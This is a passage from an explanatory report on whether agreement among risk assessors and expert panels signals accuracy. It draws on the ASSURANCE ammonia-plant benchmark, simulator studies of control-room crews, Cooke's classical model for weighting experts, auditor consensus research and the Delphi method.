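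Six of the teams used probabilistic methods to estimate how often each accident would happen. Their estimates for a rupture or disconnection of the arm that unloads trucks ranged from once in about 7 million years to once in 270 years, a factor of 25,000. If the teams were all estimating the same thing, at least one of them was off by a factor of 157 or more.

The teams also disagreed about how far the harm would reach. One team estimated that if a ship's tank ruptured, the ammonia would kill 1% of people exposed for half an hour at a distance of 65 metres, while two others put that distance at 10 kilometres. For a burst pressurised tank, the estimates ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A planner trying to keep houses out of the lethal zone would have drawn very different maps depending on which team's report they used.

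Combining frequency and harm did not make these differences disappear. The teams worked out the area in which a permanent resident would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by an accident at the plant. Its average radius was 125 metres in one analysis and 1,310 metres in another. They also estimated how many people an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year would kill, and the answers ranged from 20 to 2,000. A Dutch criterion would have allowed ten, so every team that calculated this risk would have found it too high. (The organisers had moved an imaginary population close to the plant, partly so that differences would show up.)

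### Similar rankings from very different numbers

Lauridsen and colleagues found "good consensus" among the six teams that used probabilistic methods about which accidents were the most and least likely. This is probably the project's most informative result, because the seventh team used another kind of method and got a completely different ranking.

All six probabilistic teams gave a frequency for eight of the accidents. Four of them ranked a failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most frequent, and all six ranked the bursting of a truck's tank as the least frequent. The average rank correlation between two teams, calculated from the published figures, is 0.62, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Without the truck's tank, it drops to 0.42. The teams therefore agreed more about the extremes than about the accidents in between.

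Similar rankings don't show that the order is right, though. The probabilistic teams took many of their failure rates from published databases, so if the databases give too low a rate for one type of equipment, the teams will all tend to rank it too low.

The seventh team used a deterministic method. They counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each accident, and treated accidents that needed more failures as less likely. A truck's tank could burst after only one or two failures, which made this one of the most likely accidents. A failure of the ship's unloading arm needed four, which made it one of the least likely. The probabilistic teams reached roughly the opposite answers.

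Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the deterministic method's failure to account for how strong each safeguard is. This criticism is fair. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in 1,000 times, if they fail independently, so they protect less well than a single safeguard that fails once in 10,000 times. This flaw in the deterministic method is a good reason to trust the probabilistic ranking more, but the number of teams on each side adds little to it. If the organisers had invited six deterministic teams and one probabilistic team, the majority might well have favoured the other ranking. With only one deterministic team, the project also could not establish whether two such teams would agree.

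### Giving every team the same assumptions

Part of the disagreement about frequencies arose because the teams were estimating slightly different things. For a break in the 8-inch pipe that brings ammonia to the site, they considered lengths of pipe from 10 to 1,000 metres. For a 10-inch pipe, one team assumed 20 hours of use a year, while others assumed the pipe was always in use.

The organisers therefore asked all the teams to recalculate, assuming 10 metres of pipe for each pipe accident, the same hours of use and the same number of deliveries. The next table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after the recalculation.

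| Accident | First estimates | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| 8-inch feed pipe breaks | 42 | 26 |
| Ship's unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Pressurised tank bursts | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The spread of estimates for the pipes fell to a factor of between 10 and 100, but the estimates for the truck's tank moved further apart because one team raised its figure more than 600-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues say the spread fell to that range for nearly everything except the truck's unloading arm, which is not true of the tank.

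The feed pipe is a good example of how this kind of agreement comes about. Three of the six teams gave exactly the same answer after the change, 9 in 10 million per year. All three had assumed that a metre of pipe breaks about once in 10 million years, and the rest is multiplication:

10 metres × 10⁻⁷ per metre per year × (8,000 / 8,760 hours) ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

One of these teams originally considered 966 metres of pipe and estimated a frequency about 100 times higher. It lowered its estimate because the organisers had shortened the pipe, not because anyone had learned more about how often pipes break. If the rate of once in 10 million years is wrong, all three teams are wrong by the same factor.

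The recalculation was still useful because it separated disagreements about how to interpret the accident scenario from disagreements about the results for the same scenario. For example, some teams had taken "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanishes and releases everything at once, others that the outer concrete wall still holds the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof breaks. A safety case can remove such disagreements about interpretation by stating its assumptions clearly, which Lauridsen and colleagues recommend for catastrophic accidents in particular.

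The estimates for the truck's unloading arm show a risk in removing outliers. The team with the highest estimate had split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck drives off, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flange badly. It found published failure data only for the first cause and had to guess the other three, which made up most of the total. Without this team, the highest estimate would be only 40 times the lowest. Its guesses may have been far too pessimistic, as Lauridsen and colleagues seem to think. But trucks sometimes drive off while still connected, and leaving out a cause because nobody has data on it amounts to guessing that it never happens.

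### Error ranges that are too narrow

Similar exercises preceded ASSURANCE. In 1992, Amendola, Contini and Ziomas described one in which eleven European teams had analysed an ammonia facility, and there were benchmarks of system reliability analysis in the 1980s. Lauridsen and colleagues cite Aniello Amendola, who reported in 1986 that the error ranges teams in the reliability benchmarks gave for their own results were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates.

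Suppose one team estimates a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, give or take a factor of three, and another estimates 1 in 30,000 with the same margin. The two ranges don't overlap, so at least one of them misses the true value. A team's error range typically covers the uncertainty in its inputs but not the possibility that another team would have built a different model. Someone who reads only one analysis will therefore tend to underestimate the uncertainty, and a second analysis can correct this even if nobody knows which is better.

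### Predicting how often control-room crews fail

None of these exercises could check the estimated accident frequencies against known values. Researchers who study human reliability have come closer to such a check. Human reliability analysis estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task that a plant's safety depends on, such as starting emergency cooling in time. In two large studies, teams of analysts made such estimates, and real crews then attempted the tasks in a simulator.

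NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2014, assessed fourteen analyses of tasks in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Nearly every team used a different method, so it was hard to separate the effects of the methods from those of the people using them. The follow-up was designed to fix this. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, had nine teams use four methods, with at least two teams for each method:

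- ASEP (two teams) mainly reads the chance of a wrong diagnosis off a curve, according to how much time the crew has.
- SPAR-H (two teams) starts from a basic error rate and multiplies it by factors for things like stress and complexity.
- ATHEANA (two teams) has experts work out how a situation could mislead the crew and then estimate the probabilities.
- CBDT & HCR/ORE (three teams, one of them using a hybrid) combines decision trees about possible causes of error with calculations based on time.

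The analysts visited an American nuclear plant, watched a crew in training and interviewed instructors. Four of the plant's crews then went through three simulated accidents. The people who compared the analysts' predictions with the results had to summarise the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

| Task | Crews that failed | Highest prediction divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the seals of the coolant pumps | 4 of 4 | About 10 to 30 |
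| Isolate a leaking steam generator when other events mask the leak | 3 of 4 | About 10 to 30 |
| Start emergency cooling despite a misleading flow reading | 0 of 4 | About 10 to 30 |
| Isolate a leaking steam generator, no complications | 0 of 3 | About 1,000 |

*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that teams using the same method differed by a factor of about ten or less on most tasks. This looks much better than the ASSURANCE results, but a probability can't exceed 1, so there is less room to disagree about tasks that operators are likely to fail.

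Teams often reached similar totals for different reasons. Forester and colleagues compared the analyses and found that teams with nearly the same final probability disagreed about whether the crew would misunderstand the situation or understand it but carry out the response incorrectly. The difference matters because a plant would fix the first problem with better training or displays, and the second perhaps with a simpler procedure. Forester and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement on the totals was a coincidence.

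Teams also sometimes noticed the same problem but gave it very different weights. Both SPAR-H teams noticed the misleading flow reading. One counted it as "complexity", for which the method allows a multiplier of at most 5, and the other as a problem with the displays, for which the multiplier can be as high as 50. For the steam generator leak without complications, a routine task that crews train for often, one SPAR-H team used a complexity multiplier of 0.1 for the diagnosis and the other used 5. This difference alone changes the estimated probability of a wrong diagnosis by a factor of 50.

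One ATHEANA team spent 250 hours on its analysis and the other spent 90, but across the study, more detailed analyses did not clearly lead to better numbers. The 250-hour team had expected the masked leak to be the hardest task, but revised that expectation when its calculation gave the pump seals a higher probability of failure.

That calculation ranked the two tasks in the same order as the crews' results, but a check cannot catch many mistakes if it is overridden whenever it conflicts with the calculation.

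### Where the teams agreed and were wrong

Protecting the pump seals was the hardest task, and many teams underestimated its difficulty. An electrical failure kept the crew busy while the seals lost their cooling. The crew had seven to nine minutes to stop the coolant pumps and start a backup pump before the seals reached 230°F (110°C). All four crews stopped the coolant pumps, but none started the backup pump.

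Forester and colleagues traced some of the low predictions to the interviews. One team, which had done little analysis of its own, gave a low probability of failure after an instructor said the task would be easy. Another team had analysed the scenario in detail, but an instructor convinced it that the task would be easy too. A third team asked the instructors to talk through the procedure step by step instead of asking whether the crews would manage, and it then expected more trouble. The first two teams worked separately but relied on the same kind of source and made the same mistake.

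Small errors in the time had large effects here. In one method, changing the time from seven minutes to nine raises the probability of failure from 1% to 100%.

The international study found similar errors. In one scenario, a relief valve was partly open, and crews had five minutes to order a second valve closed to block the leak. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, which reports on both studies, records that all seven crews succeeded when the indicator showed the relief valve as open, and all seven failed when it wrongly showed the valve as closed. The analysts predicted that the wrong indicator would make the task harder, but a notable number of their estimates were below the range that the crews' results supported. The same happened with other difficult tasks.

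The analysts could also be too pessimistic together. In another scenario, seven of ten crews started emergency cooling too late to meet a first deadline, and the analysts had to predict how many of those seven would also miss a later one. All seven met it, and many of the analysts had given probabilities above the range the results supported. Following normal practice, every team had assumed that missing the first deadline would either make a crew more likely to miss the second or have no effect. None allowed for the possibility that crews who had just missed a deadline were about to act.

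The teams' predictions agreed most closely on a task that no crew attempted. The American study included a version of the emergency cooling task that would arise only if the crew let the reactor shut down automatically. Eight of the nine predictions were well within a factor of ten of each other, and the two ATHEANA teams gave exactly the same figure. But every crew shut the reactor down by hand, so nobody knows whether these predictions were accurate.

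### How much a few crews can prove

The simulator results are a real test of the predictions, but a weak one for rare errors. Three crews isolated the uncomplicated steam generator leak without failing. Three successes would happen 99.7% of the time if the true failure probability were 1 in 1,000, and 73% of the time if it were 1 in 10. Forester and colleagues calculated a 90% range of 0.0006 to 0.44 for this probability. The top of that range is more than 700 times the bottom, so the results could hardly settle a disagreement in which the highest prediction was about 1,000 times the lowest.

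The results are more informative when crews fail often. Four failures out of four give a range of 0.64 to 1 for the failure probability, enough to show that a prediction of 1 in 100 was too low. The studies could therefore detect optimistic predictions for hard tasks much more easily than pessimistic predictions for easy ones, which probably explains some of the pattern in the errors they found.

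The researchers often set stricter deadlines than a normal risk analysis would, to see clear successes and failures. Some crews that were counted as failing because they missed a deadline went on to complete the task and bring the plant under control.

The rankings were more accurate than the probabilities. Most of the American teams put the tasks in about the right order of difficulty. Some reversed the two hardest, but the crews' results barely separate those two, with three failures out of four on one and four out of four on the other. This gives some support to using analysts' rankings to decide what to fix first, at least for control-room tasks. It doesn't show whether the ASSURANCE teams ranked their accidents correctly, because they were ranking equipment failures that nobody could stage.

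### Testing the physics of a release

Some parts of a risk analysis are much easier to check. Researchers can release ammonia on an empty test site and measure its concentration at several distances. Between 2021 and 2024, 21 modelling groups compared their predictions of how ammonia spreads through the air with measurements from such field trials. If all 21 had predicted too low a concentration, the error would have shown up in the comparison, however closely the groups agreed.

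In ASSURANCE, the teams' agreement about consequences depended partly on how well understood the physics was. The teams agreed on what fraction of pressurised ammonia turns to vapour as it escapes, and their estimates of the flow from a short pipe were fairly close because they all used the same well-established equation. They disagreed most about ammonia spilled from a ship onto water, where their estimates of how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. More experiments could narrow that range.

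Experiments are much less helpful for estimating how often rare accidents happen. Two ASSURANCE teams estimated that the refrigerated tank would rupture 5 times in 10 million years, and supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 6 million years of tank operation without a rupture. Reviewers can therefore use field trials to check the predicted size of an ammonia cloud, but they still have to judge how often the tank will release one.

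## Expert panels scored against known answers

Organisers of an expert panel can judge an expert's estimates of unknown quantities by also asking the expert about quantities whose values the organisers already know. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for doing this in the 1980s and called it the classical model, after classical hypothesis testing. Organisers have since used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions, sea level rise and food poisoning. Researchers can also use the answers collected to examine whether experts who agree with each other tend to be right.

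### How the classical model scores an expert

A typical panel has about eleven experts. They estimate the quantities the organisers want to know, and they also answer about fourteen calibration questions. These come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers or will soon learn them. For a panel on food poisoning, one question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

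Experts give three values for each quantity. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. The three values create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, gives the statistic that measures how far an expert departs from these proportions:

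2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where N is the number of calibration questions, pᵢ is the proportion of answers that should fall in interval i, and sᵢ is the proportion that did. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose expert G answers ten calibration questions. The truth falls below G's lowest value twice, above the highest value twice, and in each of the two middle intervals three times. The statistic is

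20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] ≈ 6.2.

A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a 10% chance of a value at least this high, so G's statistical accuracy is 0.10. The distribution is only a rough approximation with so few questions. If G had the same proportions over twenty questions, its statistical accuracy would drop to 0.006, because bad luck is less likely to produce those proportions over more questions.

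An expert could score well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. The organisers start from a flat distribution over all plausible values and calculate how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is. Suppose the plausible values run from 0 to 100, and G typically gives a range like 20, 30 and 40. The four intervals then cover 20%, 10%, 10% and 60% of the plausible values, and G's informativeness is

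0.05 ln(0.05/0.2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.1) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.1) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.6) ≈ 1.16.

The combined score is the product of the two scores. The next table compares G with expert H, who typically gives a range like 10, 30 and 60.

| | Ideal | Expert G | Expert H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth below the 5% value | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
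| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | | 1.16 | 0.41 |
| Combined score | | 0.12 | 0.28 |

If the organisers weight the two experts by their combined scores, H gets 70% and G gets 30%. But G might get no weight, because the model excludes anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold, and the organisers choose the threshold that gives the weighted panel the best score on the calibration questions.

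Differences in statistical accuracy usually matter much more than differences in informativeness. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, report that the best and worst experts in a panel generally differ in statistical accuracy by a factor of 10,000 or more. Only 133 of 516 experts had a statistical accuracy score above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

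A test of ten questions can still miss severe overconfidence. Cooke simulated an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With ten questions, this expert has a 46% chance of scoring above 0.05 and a 14% chance of beating a perfectly calibrated expert.

### Agreement in forty panels

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) used these data to test whether agreement is a sign of a good panel. The analysis covered 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten calibration questions. The 698 experts made more than 10,000 estimates of 586 quantities with known values.

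Cooke measured agreement in two ways. Two experts agree on direction if their middle values are both too high or both too low. They agree on coverage if their 90% ranges both contain the truth or both miss it. For each panel, Cooke subtracted the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement. If all the experts were perfectly calibrated and erred independently, this net agreement would be zero for direction and 0.64 for coverage.

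The experts erred in the same direction much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. They also agreed on coverage more than independence would predict, but by a smaller margin. Cooke also recorded where the truth fell in each expert's distribution, and these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If their errors on the original scale had the same correlation, even a very large panel would be worth only about 2.6 independent experts.

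Panels whose experts disagreed more about direction had better average statistical accuracy, and this correlation was statistically significant. But panels with more agreement did better when Cooke measured performance by the percentage error of the panel's average estimate. Larger panels had better average statistical accuracy but larger percentage errors. None of these relationships was strong, and Cooke concludes that agreement does not predict how well a panel performs.

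Extreme estimates probably contribute to the conflicting results. If nine experts put a quantity at 100 and the tenth puts it at 100,000, their average is about 10,000. A panel with such an outlier has low agreement and a huge percentage error, even if most of its experts are well calibrated. Statistical accuracy is less sensitive to outliers because an expert who misses by a factor of 1,000 is penalized no more than one who narrowly misses.

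Such outliers were common enough that the average percentage error did not stabilize as Cooke added more estimates. Averaging the experts' middle values was hardly better than picking an expert at random. Across the 40 panels, the mean error of the average estimate was about 23,000 times the true value, compared with 6.3 times for the expert with the best statistical accuracy in each panel. This comparison is less impressive than it looks because Cooke picked the best experts using the same questions, and because one average that was wrong by eight orders of magnitude is enough to explain the 23,000 figure.

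Based on these results, Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, recommends combining experts' probability distributions rather than their single best guesses. Adding experts, or making a panel more diverse, made averages of single estimates worse. When the experts gave distributions, both changes improved the panel's statistical accuracy, which was associated with smaller errors.

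The averaging method matters for failure probabilities, where assessors often differ by large factors. Suppose one assessor says 1 in 9,000 and another 1 in 1,000, each give or take a factor of three. The average is 1 in 1,800, which is mostly determined by the more pessimistic assessor. If we average their probability distributions instead, the median is 1 in 3,000. For the ground beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true answer of 200.

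### Why agreement can point either way

Cooke also tested whether, within each panel, experts who agreed more with their colleagues about coverage had better statistical accuracy. They did in some panels, but in others they were much less accurate than the dissenters. The correlation averaged −0.08 over the 40 panels, so agreement appeared to be almost useless as a guide to accuracy.

But the direction of the relationship depended on the panel's average statistical accuracy. Experts who agreed with the others tended to score well in panels with a high average, while dissenters tended to score well in panels with a low one. The rank correlation between a panel's average accuracy and the strength of this relationship was 0.68.

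We can see why with a little algebra. Suppose an expert's ranges contain the truth a share h of the time, and the other experts' ranges do so a share c of the time. If their misses are independent, the expert agrees with another expert about coverage at a rate of

hc + (1 − h)(1 − c).

When c is above one half, an expert's expected agreement with the panel rises with h, so better experts agree with it more. When c is below one half, expected agreement falls with h. The next table gives examples.

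| How often the expert's range contains the truth | Agreement if the others' ranges contain it 80% of the time | Agreement if the others' ranges contain it 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 34% |
| 60% | 56% | 46% |
| 20% | 32% | 62% |

An expert who agrees with the others 62% of the time could therefore be fairly good in one panel and terrible in another. To interpret the 62%, we have to know whether the panel is accurate, which is what we hoped to learn from the agreement. We had the same problem with the two assessors who agreed on 82% of claims, but there we could assume that they did better than chance. Here we would have to assume that most experts' 90% ranges contain the truth at least half the time, and overconfident experts sometimes fall short of that.

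Cooke calls the result "hardly surprising", and some of it follows from how the measure works. Also, nobody can calculate either measure of agreement without the right answers. Reviewers of a safety case can see that their estimates are close together, but not whether the true value lies above all of them.

### Whether weighting experts by score works

Calibration questions may identify the good experts even if agreement can't. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this with 49 panels. They used about 80% of each panel's calibration questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to compare the weighted panel with one in which every expert counted equally. For a panel with ten questions, they averaged the results over all 45 ways of choosing eight to set the weights.

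Weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 panels. If the weighting made no difference, the chance of a result this good would be about two in ten million. The advantage was larger in panels with at least one good expert. The performance-weighted score was typically 2.1 times the equally weighted score where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 times in the other panels.

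Performance weights are designed to improve the combined score, and the gain in that score came entirely from narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy on the test questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. The loss is small, but it may matter in a safety case, where a range that is too narrow can hide the possibility that a system is dangerous. A regulator might reasonably prefer the wider range.

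Performance weighting also improved the panels' best guesses less than the headline figures suggest. Averaging experts' middle values gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as combining their distributions with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% reduction, but it is a reduction of about 39%. Combining the distributions with equal weights achieved most of that reduction, since the typical error from averaging middle values was 1.46 times as large as the error from the equal-weight combination. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, which requires no calibration questions.

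The researchers also tested whether experts differ in skill or some were just lucky. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each artificial expert had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If the differences between experts were only luck, the original panel's average statistical accuracy should exceed that of 95% of its shuffled versions in about 5% of panels, or two or three of the 49, but it did so in 20. Some people are evidently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, although the researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

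The weights given to experts can be unstable. For a panel of 20 experts on ice sheets, the researchers calculated weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions out of 16. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those had weights that ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that their test supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

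Other researchers have found less benefit from performance weighting. According to Cooke's 2013 paper, Robert Clemen left out one calibration question at a time, predicted it from the rest, and found that performance weighting did better in only 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used a similar method on 40 studies and found no significant difference.

Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads half the time. Weighting the experts by how well they predicted all the tosses gives them equal weight and a correct forecast of 50%. But if we leave out one tails, the remaining tosses include one more heads than tails. The first expert then gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast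 for the missing toss is 68% heads. Leaving out a heads tilts the forecast toward tails by the same amount, so the forecast always favors the wrong result. This is a good objection to leaving out one question at a time, but the 2020 study left out about a fifth of the questions at a time and should suffer less from the problem.

### Finding calibration questions for a safety case

A more basic objection is that skill on calibration questions may not carry over to the questions that matter. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) summarises a dispute about this between Cooke and the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe. Bolger and Rowe argue that the calibration questions mainly reward skill at expressing uncertainty. An assessor who knows little about valves but gives suitably wide ranges could therefore outscore an engineer who gives more accurate estimates but ranges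 that are too narrow. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward good calibration, and he sees no reason it would not carry over to the other questions.

Calibration probably carries over between similar questions. The shuffling test supports this, since experts who did well on some questions in a panel tended to do well on others. But the organisers had chosen all of those questions because they could get the answers, so the test can't show whether the same experts are well calibrated about events that almost never happen.

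For the invented trip function at the chemical plant, the organisers could ask how many pressure sensors of the same type technicians found blocked last year, how long the valve takes to close, or how often operators at similar plants forgot to restore a bypassed trip. Maintenance records might contain all of these answers, and the questions would be a reasonable test of whether an assessor understands the components. However, the claim in the safety case is that the whole function fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which also depends on how failures combine and whether the engineers have overlooked something. Calibration questions about the whole function would require records of enough similar functions, and with those records the reviewers would hardly need a panel.

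The 49 panels also used too few questions to show much about how well experts judge extremes, where most of the risk in a safety case lies. To establish with 95% confidence that the truth exceeds an expert's upper limits less than once in 1,000 times, the organisers would need about 3,000 calibration questions without a single miss, for the same reason that the plant would need about 3,000 successful tests. The panels used between 8 and 48 questions, which was enough to tell whether experts' 90% ranges were much too narrow.

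Calibration questions could still be useful for parts of a safety case. The panels already cover errors by air traffic controllers (five experts), errors by flight crews (five) and underground cast-iron gas pipes (eleven). Simulator studies of control-room crews could also supply questions about human error. Cooke and colleagues suggest starting from an experiment that would answer the real question but is impractical, then looking for similar measurements that somebody has made but not published. They add that finding good questions requires thorough knowledge of the subject, and that in the ice sheet study, agreeing on the questions took longer than generating them.

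### Auditors who agreed on a guess

Accounting researchers often don't know whether an auditor's judgement is right, so they have often used consensus as a substitute for accuracy. In 1985, Alison Ashton examined whether consensus implies accuracy. Keasey and Watson (1989) followed with a note on a new measure of consensus, *Consensus and accuracy in accounting studies of decision-making*.

A later study shows when agreement fails as a substitute for accuracy. In *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, Davis and colleagues (2000) asked auditors to estimate how often errors occur in the accounts of manufacturers, natural resource companies and banks. They chose this task because auditors were known to be moderately accurate at it at best.

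For manufacturing, auditors who were closer to the consensus were also more accurate. This held for natural resources only among auditors with more than 12 months' experience in the industry, and for banking only among those with more than 36 months. Auditors with little experience of these two industries seem to have based their guesses on the error frequencies they knew from manufacturing. Their guesses were much the same, so they agreed with each other, but their accuracy was low.

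The inexperienced auditors had the same knowledge but applied it to an industry where it didn't fit. Safety assessors who move from railways to driverless cars might similarly misapply the failure rates they remember.

Even without a shared guess, agreement is a worse guide to who is accurate when most assessors are inaccurate. If assessors' errors are unrelated, the correlation between two assessors' ratings is the product of each one's correlation with the truth. Suppose one assessor's correlation with the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If a colleague's correlation with the truth is 0.9, the correlation between the two assessors rises from 0.45 to 0.63, which we might notice. If the colleague's is only 0.2, the correlation between the two rises from 0.10 to 0.14, and random variation would easily hide the change.

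Extra information can also increase agreement without making it clear whether the judgements have improved. William Oliver reported in 2017 that contextual information raised consensus among medical examiners by 18%. On one view, this increase is a reason to provide the information, since doctors normally use a patient's history to interpret an injury. Itiel Dror and colleagues objected in 2018 that greater consensus does not mean greater accuracy, because the information may have biased all the examiners in the same direction.

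Both explanations predict more agreement, so an increase of 18% doesn't show which is right. If examiners are correctly told that a patient fell down the stairs, their greater agreement probably comes with a better diagnosis. But if the police wrongly suspect an assault and tell the examiners so, the examiners might agree just as closely on the wrong cause. To find out, researchers would have to use injuries with a known cause and give some examiners misleading information. Safety case reviewers face a similar choice about whether to read the developer's explanation of a test result before forming their own opinion.

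### When expert judgements of risk deserve trust

Rae and Alexander asked more generally whether experts are better than other people at estimating the risk of major accidents. They considered whether experts might have information that others lack, understand the causes of accidents better, or simply be better at forecasting.

They doubt that experts have much useful private information about rare accidents, because too few have happened to learn from. Like Strigini, they point out that experts get little feedback on their estimates. Even under favourable conditions, experts' advantage over lay people can be small. In one experiment, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people at estimating death rates of the kind they dealt with at work.

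A general talent for forecasting is also hard to establish here. Some people have done unusually well in large forecasting competitions, but the questions were mostly about news and politics, so their success may partly reflect knowledge of current affairs. Rae and Alexander see past performance as the only way to identify good forecasters, and accidents are too rare to provide enough of a record.

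Rae and Alexander find it more plausible that experts have a better understanding of causes. An engineer who knows the relevant physics can predict how a loaded beam will bend or how a fire will spread. This advantage is greatest when the answer depends on a few well-understood physical laws, and smallest when it isn't clear what the model should include. An assessor may therefore deserve trust on whether the trip valve can close against a given pressure, but much less on whether the whole function will fail once in 1,000 demands. Rae and Alexander think that for systems like this, an expert's probability is in practice a numerical endorsement of the design and the process that produced it.

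Combining experts' estimates does not supply the missing knowledge. Rae and Alexander think it helps unless every estimate errs in the same direction, and reviewers usually can't tell whether this has happened. Rae and Alexander also criticize elaborate ways of combining opinions, citing a review that found more than thirty papers using one such method, Bayesian belief networks, to estimate the risk of shipping accidents. None of the papers showed that the method made the estimates more accurate.

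The panel data support some of these arguments better than others. About three quarters of the experts in the 49 panels failed the usual test of statistical accuracy, which fits Rae and Alexander's warning that experts tend to be overconfident. The shuffling test also supports their view that past performance can identify better forecasters, at least where there is a record of it.

Their advice to use a simple average looks weaker. They argue that combining forecasts almost always improves them and that averaging is enough. But in Cooke's 40 panels, averaging the experts' middle values was barely better than choosing an expert at random. A likely reason is that very large overestimates dominated the average, since underestimates of a positive quantity can't be large enough to cancel them. An average may work well for the weight of an ox, where nobody is wrong by a factor of 1,000, and still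 be a bad choice for failure probabilities. Large overestimates are less of a problem if the experts give distributions, and taking the middle estimate or averaging on a logarithmic scale should help too.

Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in most of the panels, which also makes it a partial exception to the claim that complicated methods add nothing. But its advantage came from narrower ranges on questions with known answers, so it doesn't undermine Rae and Alexander's main concern about rare accidents.

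Rae and Alexander's central claim, that experts deserve more trust on well-understood local causes, has not yet been tested against the panel data. Researchers could test at least part of it with the existing answers by sorting the 586 quantities according to whether the answer follows from a well-understood mechanism, ideally without seeing how the experts did, and then comparing the experts' accuracy on the two groups. If Rae and Alexander are right, the experts should be much more accurate where the mechanism is well understood, and a reviewer would have some evidence for trusting a panel more on how a valve behaves than on how often an entire plant fails.

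## Delphi experiments and the difference between convergence and accuracy

Experts on a panel can read each other's answers and change their minds, rather than give separate estimates for somebody else to combine. In the Delphi method, the best-known way to organise this, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see an anonymous summary of the group's answers between rounds. The answers usually move closer together. Khodyakov (2023), in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, writes that people often use the resulting consensus as a substitute for empirical evidence where none exists. Using consensus this way makes sense only if the answers also become more accurate.

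### How a Delphi exercise works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, developed Delphi around 1950. RAND had previously tried combining the forecasts of horse-racing tipsters, which it could check against the results within a day. Delphi's first questions were harder to check. In a 1951 RAND study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States beyond repair. One said 167 and another 367, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer described Delphi's purpose as getting the "most reliable opinion consensus" from a group of experts.

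The organisers choose a panel, often of five to twenty people. Each expert privately answers a questionnaire, ideally giving reasons. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median and the range that contains the middle half of them, without saying who gave which answer. The experts reconsider and answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the organisers invited anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half to defend it or change it.

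After two to four rounds, the organisers stop and combine the final answers, usually with equal weights. Some stop after a fixed number of rounds, others when the answers no longer change much. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, suggests stopping once the answers vary little enough, but studies differ a lot in what they count as little enough. A 2014 review of how Delphi studies define consensus covered 98 studies that set out to assess it, and only 72 of them defined it. The researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus in 86 studies, but they had set a threshold in advance in only 42 of those.

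Delphi panels are anonymous mainly because people in meetings tend to defer to whoever is most senior or most stubborn, and find it embarrassing to change their minds in front of colleagues. A junior engineer who thinks the chief engineer is wrong can say so more easily in an anonymous questionnaire. The drawback is that nobody has to answer for a careless estimate.

### Two ways for a panel to converge

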